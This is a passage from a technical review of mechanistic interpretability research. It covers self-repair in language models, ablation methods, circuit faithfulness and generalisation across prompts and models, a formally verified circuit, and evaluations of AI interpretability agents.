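| Backup | Attends less to the name and raises its logit only a little | Attends more to it and raises its logit more |

The two kinds also seem to read different information. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the right name had little effect on most backup heads, so these heads must respond to something else that the name movers write. McDougall and colleagues did not identify what it is.

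The negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 suppresses a token less when head 10.7 has already lowered its logit, so removing 10.7 increases 11.10's suppression. This explains why removing either head from the name-mover circuit made much less difference than removing both.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained without dropout, so at least this form of self-repair doesn't require dropout.

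### Self-repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair at a larger scale in 2023. When they removed whole layers from DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B as it completed factual statements, later layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows lost heads. They also found that late MLPs partly cancel what earlier layers write, so removing an earlier layer also reduces this cancellation.

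Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the same thing happens when researchers remove single heads on ordinary text. They used resample ablation on models from several families, with up to a million tokens of text for each. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

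To study each head doing its usual job, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the later-layer heads triggered self-repair, but it rarely restored the full effect. The amount of self-repair also varied widely between tokens for the same head. Sometimes later components overcorrected, leaving the correct token's logit higher than before the ablation. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much removing them hurt the model's output. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation, and they described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

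One of them is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it,

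change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. The 2% rescaling repairs more than half of the loss, even though no later component changes its output.

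Self-repair through normalisation is clear in Pythia models. They run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair there too. They estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough, partly because they clipped each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average.

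The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works the same way, except that in anti-erasure the cancelling components are MLP neurons. A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of the cases studied, although the layer has 11,008 neurons.

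The most important of these neurons vary from token to token, so they don't form a fixed repair circuit. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly after an ablation, and that many of these changes cancel out. Researchers can describe what the erasing neurons do on a given prompt, but nobody has a short description of which neurons will do it on the next prompt.

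### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Normalisation and anti-erasure can compensate for an ablation without any component doing more of the original task. Backup name movers, by contrast, copy the right name more strongly when the main heads are removed. They are hard to find in the unaltered model because removing any one of them has little effect. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to find such heads. It measures the effect of removing a head with and without the main heads in place, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are absent.

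If v is the list of changes in the logits when researchers remove a head, pᵢ is the original probability of token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities, then

effect size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

growth = effect size without the main heads − effect size with them

The effect size is the weighted variance of the logit changes, averaged over prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is the same for every token, since such a change doesn't affect the probabilities. The formula covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer.

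The change in a head's effect also includes every interaction between that head and the main ones. With three main heads, the head has three interactions with single main heads, three with pairs and one with all three. CoAx obtains the total of these seven interactions by comparing two measurements, whereas measuring each separately would take many more runs.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had listed. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

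| How the method ranks heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the unaltered model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the unaltered model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking included only four of the eight backups, though a random ranking would include an average of about 0.5 backups. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two effect sizes instead of their difference scored even higher, at 0.984. Gong and colleagues kept the difference because it has the exact link to interactions and avoids dividing by effects close to zero.

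Gong and colleagues checked whether CoAx could do well just by picking heads that become important after any large disturbance, or by favouring late layers. They tested 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40. CoAx still scored 0.909 when they ranked only heads from the last three layers, where all eight backups lie. Keeping layer normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation explains only a small part of their response.

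Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers, which makes the test partly circular. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the unaltered model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. The list had five heads, three of them known backups, and CoAx scored 0.983 on it. Someone who knows what to look for can also detect the backups in the unaltered model. On the original list, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96 without any ablation.

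A high ranking alone doesn't show that a head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their original outputs to keep them from responding. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, and holding CoAx's top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with large variation between samples.

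The evidence is weaker for heads other than name movers. Gong and colleagues removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, then compared CoAx's scores with each remaining head's repair on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. Their main experiments rank attention heads, and they didn't test the greater-than circuit, which relies on four late MLPs, so any backups it has remain unknown.

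They also removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight other models, along with ten more heads that CoAx selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing CoAx's choices in three models, and the best gradient-based method did slightly better than CoAx on average. So CoAx's advantage in finding backup name movers doesn't clearly carry over to induction.

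### A fixed response instead of a switch

CoAx compares a head's effect with and without the main heads, so it doesn't show how the effect changes in between. A backup head might switch on when the main signal falls below some level, or it might respond in proportion to that signal all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a proportional response in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Let a be one number in a main head's output on the original prompt, and let m be halfway between a and its value on the partner prompt. Setting this number to v gives a dose of

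dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

At dose 1, the main head works normally. At dose 0, its output no longer favours either answer, and at dose −1, its output has the value from the partner prompt.

Every ordinary ablation has a dose, but researchers seldom know it. Suppose the value is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on its partner, so the midpoint m is 4. Mean ablation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0, and resample ablation with a value of 5 gives 0.5. Zero ablation gives (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2, which pushes the signal further towards the wrong answer than a complete swap, whose dose is −1.

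Ahmad and colleagues then measured a later head's contribution E, the amount by which the preference for the right answer falls when they replace that head's output with its value on the partner prompt. They propose that

E = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is what the head contributes when the main heads favour neither answer, and "gain" is its response to them. If the gain is negative, the head works against the main heads. The table compares a head whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose gain is −0.5 with an imaginary head that switches on at dose 0:

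| Dose | Proportional response | Head that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |

Both heads look dormant in the unaltered model (dose 1) and contribute 0.5 at dose 0, so an experiment that tests only those two doses can't distinguish the heads. In the head with the proportional response, a positive and a negative term cancel at dose 1, and lowering the dose weakens the negative term.

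In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads from the name-mover circuit in later layers:

| Head | Role | Gain | Fits the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
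| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No measurable response |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No measurable response |

(Head 11.6 is not among the original eight backups, but Gong and colleagues' second list includes it.) The seven heads that fit a straight line all have negative gains. Head 10.7 has by far the largest, as copy suppression would predict. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at doses 1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 well. Head 11.10 also followed a straight line once they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, which is consistent with McDougall and colleagues' finding that 11.10 responds to what 10.7 has already suppressed.

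The same pattern appeared in four instruction-tuned models classifying statements as true or false. The main components in each model were one or two neurons, and 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable gain.

Gong and colleagues' results also point to a gradual response. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the average damage from removing one backup head at each stage. The damage rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in nearly equal steps with no sign of a threshold. Even their mathematical example of a perfectly dormant backup responds proportionally. It contributes 1 − q, where q is the strength of the main signal from 0 to 1. This is Ahmad and colleagues' formula with an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −1.

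The two accounts are therefore compatible. A head can act as a backup, contributing little until researchers remove the main heads, and still have a fixed proportional response. Every response is fixed in the sense that ablation doesn't change the weights, but Ahmad and colleagues also claim that the response is approximately linear.

Their evidence for this claim in the name task is limited, since only four of the original eight backups clearly fit the line. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, although Gong and colleagues saw the direct contribution of 10.6 rise from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two name movers and measured contributions differently, which may explain the disagreement. The remaining two backups, 9.0 and 9.7, share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0. Their outputs can't respond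 to the removal of any name mover, so they can't be heads that start copying more under either account.

The doses used to check the line also lie between the doses used to fit it, so a good fit there shows that the response is smooth, not that it is exactly straight. In the true-or-false task, a slightly curved line predicted the responses at these doses much better than a straight one. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the responses level off and the formula fails. The result for individual heads also depends on how the data are analyzed. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the data at dose 1, two of the later heads no longer fitted, and one earlier head that the name movers can't influence appeared to fit.

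### Reading the result of an ablation

A small loss after an ablation can have several causes, and its interpretation depends on the cause. With copy suppression or anti-erasure, the loss correctly measures what the head adds after later components have responded to it. In the earlier example, the head writes 1.0 and a later neuron cancels most of it, so the model loses only 0.3 without the head. The researcher's only mistake would be to conclude that the head writes little.

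If layer normalisation causes the repair, the small loss comes partly from the ablation itself. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, because it can change the norm of the residual stream most. They also recommend path patching, because it changes fewer activations.

When a model has backup heads, the loss after the main heads are ablated measures how well the model performs without them, which may be weak evidence of what those heads do when they are present. Ablating the main and backup heads together better measures how much the task depends on the group, though the result can still depend on which backup heads the researcher knows about.

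The dose account also implies that two ablations of the same head may not be comparable. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives the two name movers, and the typical dose was close to 0 for both. But for head 9.6, 40% of the prompt pairs fell outside the range where the formula holds, compared with 8% for head 9.9. An average over prompts therefore mixes weak, complete and excessive removals. Varying the dose in steps avoids this and also shows whether a later head responds gradually or suddenly.

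Ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite these problems. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even after partial repair. Ablation is more likely to mislead for components near the cutoff, and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers. Rushing and Nanda also report from informal experience that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, perhaps because models need them on nearly every prompt.

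Self-repair doesn't always preserve a behaviour when researchers remove the whole circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. After "The victim was examined by the", a person is more likely to come next, while after "The victim was blinded by the", the next noun can be a thing. The researchers found circuits for this choice in GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and reported that each circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Removing the same number of random connections did much less damage than removing the circuit.

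The circuits are large, though. Recovering 85% of the behaviour took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13% in the other models. Most of the important components were MLPs spread over many layers. A circuit this large may already contain components that would back one another up, in which case removing all of it would leave little to repair the behaviour.

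## Whether the circuits hold for other prompts, measurements and models (2023 to 2026)

Most of the circuits described so far come from studies that used one family of prompts, one way of running the circuit alone and one model, usually GPT-2 small. Later studies varied each of these.

### Prompts in which both names repeat

The name-mover procedure discards every name that occurs more than once, so it should fail when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues had tried GPT-2 small on such prompts, but not the circuit alone. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both. They altered the usual prompts by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and then by also adding "Mary sat on a bench". Here are the average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind:

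| Prompt | Full model | 26-head circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model does worse when Mary's name recurs, although a logit difference of 2.12 still makes the right name about eight times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit alone does much better than the full model on the altered prompts, so it no longer explains the model's behavior on them.

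Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit by itself:

1. They replace everything outside the circuit with average values.
2. The original prompts never repeat Mary's name, so the circuit has no path from a second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Averaging removes that path.
3. The second "John" is then the only repeated name that these heads can report.
4. The S-inhibition heads lower attention to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

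The test therefore removes the information that makes the altered prompts difficult. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still tends to answer correctly.

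The researchers then used path patching to find a new circuit for each kind of altered prompt. Both circuits have the same 26 heads and 110 connections as the original, and add only connections from the later mentions of Mary. The circuit for prompts that name her twice has 10 extra connections, and the one for prompts that name her three times has 20. The two circuits produced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively, so they still miss part of the mechanism.

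Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its heads and most of its connections do, but the procedure that Wang and colleagues described does not, because discarding every repeated name would leave no name to output. Something else must determine which repeated name the model suppresses. Previous-token head 2.2 may influence this, since it attends mostly to whichever name comes first and the model does better when that name is Mary's. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to later work.

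### The prompts on which a circuit does worst

An average score can hide prompts on which a circuit and its model disagree completely. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for these prompts. They tested the name-mover circuit, the greater-than circuit and a circuit in a four-layer model that fills in parameter names in Python documentation. They measured disagreement by the KL divergence,

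KL = Σ p(token) · log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

where p is the model's probability for each token in the vocabulary and q is the circuit's. The result is zero if the two agree exactly. A value of 0.59 means that the circuit typically gives the tokens the model favours a little over half the probability that the model gives them.

They used resample ablation, so each measurement needed a second prompt to supply the replacement activations. In the main test, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts. In a milder test, they matched the prompts in each pair as earlier studies had done. For the name task, the two prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names.

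| Circuit | Any pair: average | Any pair: worst | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit is by far the most reliable of the three. On its worst matched pair, its output differs from the model's about as much as the name-mover circuit's does on average. The largest differences in the main test came from pairing a late start year such as 1694, which has only a few right answers, with a replacement year ending in 01, for which almost any answer is right. Even in these cases, the circuit and the model had the same top prediction.

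The worst-matched pairs show a subtler difference. For a period starting in 1520, the model's top three predictions were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are correct, but the model seems to favor round years, and the circuit no longer does.

The name-mover circuit gets some prompts wrong that the full model gets right. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob are together and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit repeats the giver's name while the model answers correctly.

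Results in the main test were especially bad for prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify any. Wang and colleagues had already noted that the kind of gift could affect the answer. The data include only eight objects, so the test may have missed other kinds of failure.

The main test sets a harsh standard for the name-mover circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think it fair to change the object and place because neither should matter under the three-step procedure. But the KL divergence also depends on how likely the model is to continue with "the" or "them", whereas Wang and colleagues meant the circuit to explain only the choice between two names. The matched pairs are a fairer test of that claim, and the divergence on them was below 2.49 in 99% of cases, so the worst failures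 are rare.

### Conflicting accuracies for GPT-2 small

Even the behaviour that the name-mover circuit explains looks different from one study to another. Three studies of GPT-2 small report very different results:

| Study | Prompts | Right name ranks above the other name | Right name is the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | 99.3% | Not reported |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | 300 | Not reported | 79.7% |
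| Xu | 500 | 57% | 13% |

The 99.3% is compatible with the 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. The 99.3% is how often the model ranks the right name above the other one, while the 79.7% is how often the first word it produces is the right name.

Most of the failures in that study involve a single object. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, where its accuracy was 92.5%. The effect held across five random sets of prompts, with failure rates for the keys between 75% and 93%.

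The study also found an internal feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", that was much more active on failed prompts. Setting it to zero only changed accuracy on these prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so it probably wasn't the cause of the failures. A simpler possible explanation is that "the keys to" is often followed by "the house" or "the car". The name-mover circuit may still be choosing the right name while other parts of the model predict a word that isn't a name.

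Xu's 57% is close to guessing, and the difference in measures can't explain it because it counts the same thing as the 99.3%. The prompts are also very similar to the original ones, with both name orders equally common. Other researchers, including Nainani et al. and Gong et al., have confirmed that the model can do the task.

The low figure therefore probably comes from a problem in the setup. Xu chose words that are single tokens in three larger models but doesn't report checking this for GPT-2 small. A name that splits into several tokens could spoil the comparison, but many names would have to split to produce a result this low, so the cause remains unclear.

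### How the method changes the score

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers measure it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into a test:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement value;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only some;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one;
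- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven published studies, no two made all six choices the same way. Scores of 87% in one paper and 90% in another are therefore weak evidence of which circuit is better.

The name-mover circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on how the ablation was done. The original 87% came from mean-ablating heads at particular positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, while ablating at every position lowered it. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges.

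Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so the most appropriate test ablates edges at specific positions. This test gave a typical score well over 100%. As with the repeated names, a score this high means the isolated circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the test has removed something that normally works against that answer.

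The circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the circuit when they calculated the percentages first.

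The circuit scored higher when the giver's name came first, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages for mean ablation. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

Scores also vary widely between prompts when the method stays the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the variation isn't limited to a few outliers. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation then divides by a tiny number. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting both average and worst-case results.

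### A circuit with a formal guarantee

Researchers can avoid arguments about scores by stating exactly what a circuit does and proving it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried this for a simpler task, closing a quotation with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. The proofs use a solver, a program that either proves a mathematical statement or finds a counterexample.

Somani first searched for a small circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. To make proofs easier, the model's attention and neurons use simpler functions than usual, and Somani removed layer normalisation after training. In one search, Somani used 768 prompts to select a 17-connection circuit, which then failed on one of 512 new prompts. On a seemingly very similar task, choosing between two kinds of closing bracket, the only circuit that was correct on all 512 new prompts contained all 144 of the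 model's attention heads.

The searches also showed that the model has more than one way to close a quotation. One circuit for this task used heads 7.11 and 9.0, but the full model still got 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right with both heads removed. With the whole circuit removed, it got 710 right, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

Somani therefore changed the model to produce a circuit that was easier to verify. Short programs replaced the attention patterns of the two heads, and further training adjusted only what these heads read and write. Head 9.0 then proved unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the token vectors to the first MLP, from there to head 7.11, and from the head to the logits. The proofs establish four properties over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts:

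- The circuit chooses the correct quote mark every time.
- Changing the irrelevant content of a prompt doesn't change the choice.
- Removing any one connection causes mistakes on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

The last property follows from a short calculation. Let m be the amount by which the right quote mark's logit exceeds the wrong one's, and let u and v be the vectors that turn the final stream into those two logits. If each number in the stream changes by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε · Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|. The choice is therefore safe as long as

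ε < m / Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

The smallest value of this limit over the 1,280 prompts was 0.0151.

These are stronger guarantees than a faithfulness score, but they cover much less. They apply only to the modified model, a choice between two tokens and a fixed list of prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to establish the first property. The proof adds most for the last property, which covers infinitely many possible changes. The work doesn't cover the name-mover or greater-than circuits, and it gives little reason to expect a small circuit found in an unmodified model could pass the same test.

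### AI agents that already know the circuit

Researchers have also begun using published circuits to test AI agents that do interpretability research. If an agent can rediscover what human researchers found, it might be reliable on new problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, including the name-mover and greater-than circuits, and it ran experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

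The agent did fairly well, but the name-mover circuit was a poor test because Claude seemed to remember it. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit, it listed the groups of heads by layer and number without running any experiments. Its answer was nearly right, though it included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads, which Wang and colleagues do not. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and mostly used different terms from the original paper.

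Memory doesn't seem to explain all of the agent's success. Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones and repeated the test. The agent did much worse once more than 70% of the mixture came from shuffled results, so it must have relied partly on the experiments. With fewer shuffled results, its performance hardly changed, either because it had memorized the answers or because it could still detect the real pattern.

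Published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head accurately could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

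They propose another test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK or OV matrices should barely change the model's output. The researchers used the size of this change as the distance between two heads, then scored how well a set of groups fits these distances, from −1 to 1. The published groups in the name-mover circuit scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. This is independent evidence that heads sharing a label such as "name mover" have similar functions. The evidence is weaker for the colour task in GPT-2 medium, where the published groups scored only 0.02.

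### The same heads, the same kinds of head or the same procedure

When researchers say a circuit recurs, they may mean that the same heads take part, that heads of the same kinds take part, or that the model follows the same procedure. The evidence differs for each claim.

Claims that the same heads are reused apply only within one model. GPT-2 small uses the same 26 heads when both names in the prompt repeat, and GPT-2 medium uses mostly the same heads for the name and colour tasks. According to Xu, a small model's induction heads end up in different places when the model is retrained from different random starting weights.

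Induction heads and successor heads appear in many models, as earlier sections describe. Xu asked whether different models also depend on the same kinds of head for a given task, and compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, so it uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

Xu selected heads in each model by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. Random heads from the same layers served as a comparison. On the name task, all three models ranked the right name above the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time, but removing the same kind of head had very different effects. The changes below are in percentage points, and accuracy means that the right name is the model's first choice:

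| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The other three tasks were greater-than, continuing a sequence, and remembering which of two people lives in which city. This table shows the kind of head whose removal did the most damage in each case:

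| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads that attend to the start year, −69 | None with a clear effect on accuracy | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next item in a sequence | Heads chosen for attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads chosen for attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
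| Which city | A group of mostly induction heads, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

The table doesn't fully support Xu's conclusion that no two of the twelve combinations have the same main kind of head with a similar effect. Previous-token heads matter most in five of the combinations, including the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, where their effects are only six points apart. A fairer summary is that the models have many of the same kinds of head but depend on them to different degrees.

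Several of the differences could also come from the method. Removing name movers didn't hurt Pythia, but self-repair can hide the importance of such heads, as it does in GPT-2 small. Removing Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together cut its accuracy to 37.6% and made it slightly prefer the wrong name. This was much worse than removing either group alone, as one would expect if they partly compensate for each other.

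Removing S-inhibition heads from OLMoE had no apparent effect on accuracy but lowered the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads still help the model prefer the right name. Similarly, on the greater-than task in OLMo, removing the heads that attend to the start year hardly changed accuracy but reduced the model's preference for later years by 1.98 logits.

Choosing heads by where they attend is also unreliable, because an attention pattern doesn't show whether a head writes the next item in a sequence. In Pythia, the top candidate for a successor head gave 91% of its attention to the token before the latest item. The large effect in OLMo is also hard to interpret, because all five chosen heads are in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered the score by 57.5 points on average. On the city task, removing the heads that seemed most relevant in Pythia raised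 its accuracy from 49% to 86%, so these heads had been hurting its performance.

Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in particular rely on previous-token heads for these tasks. The evidence comes from three tasks in one such model, and for greater-than the previous-token heads beat the task-specific ones by only about one point. The study is also a single-author preprint with an implausible result for GPT-2 small, so its findings are best treated as suggestive until others replicate them.

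The experiments provide even less evidence about whether the models follow the same procedure. For example, the greater-than circuit makes its comparison in MLPs, which Xu didn't remove. The strongest hint of a different procedure is Pythia's result on the name task. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute by supplying input to the induction heads, so removing either kind substantially damages the isolated circuit. Pythia lost 82 points without its previous-token heads but only one without its induction heads. It may use the record of the previous token in another way, or other heads may take over when the induction heads are missing. Tracing where the previous-token heads send their output, as path patching did in GPT-2 small, could distinguish these explanations.
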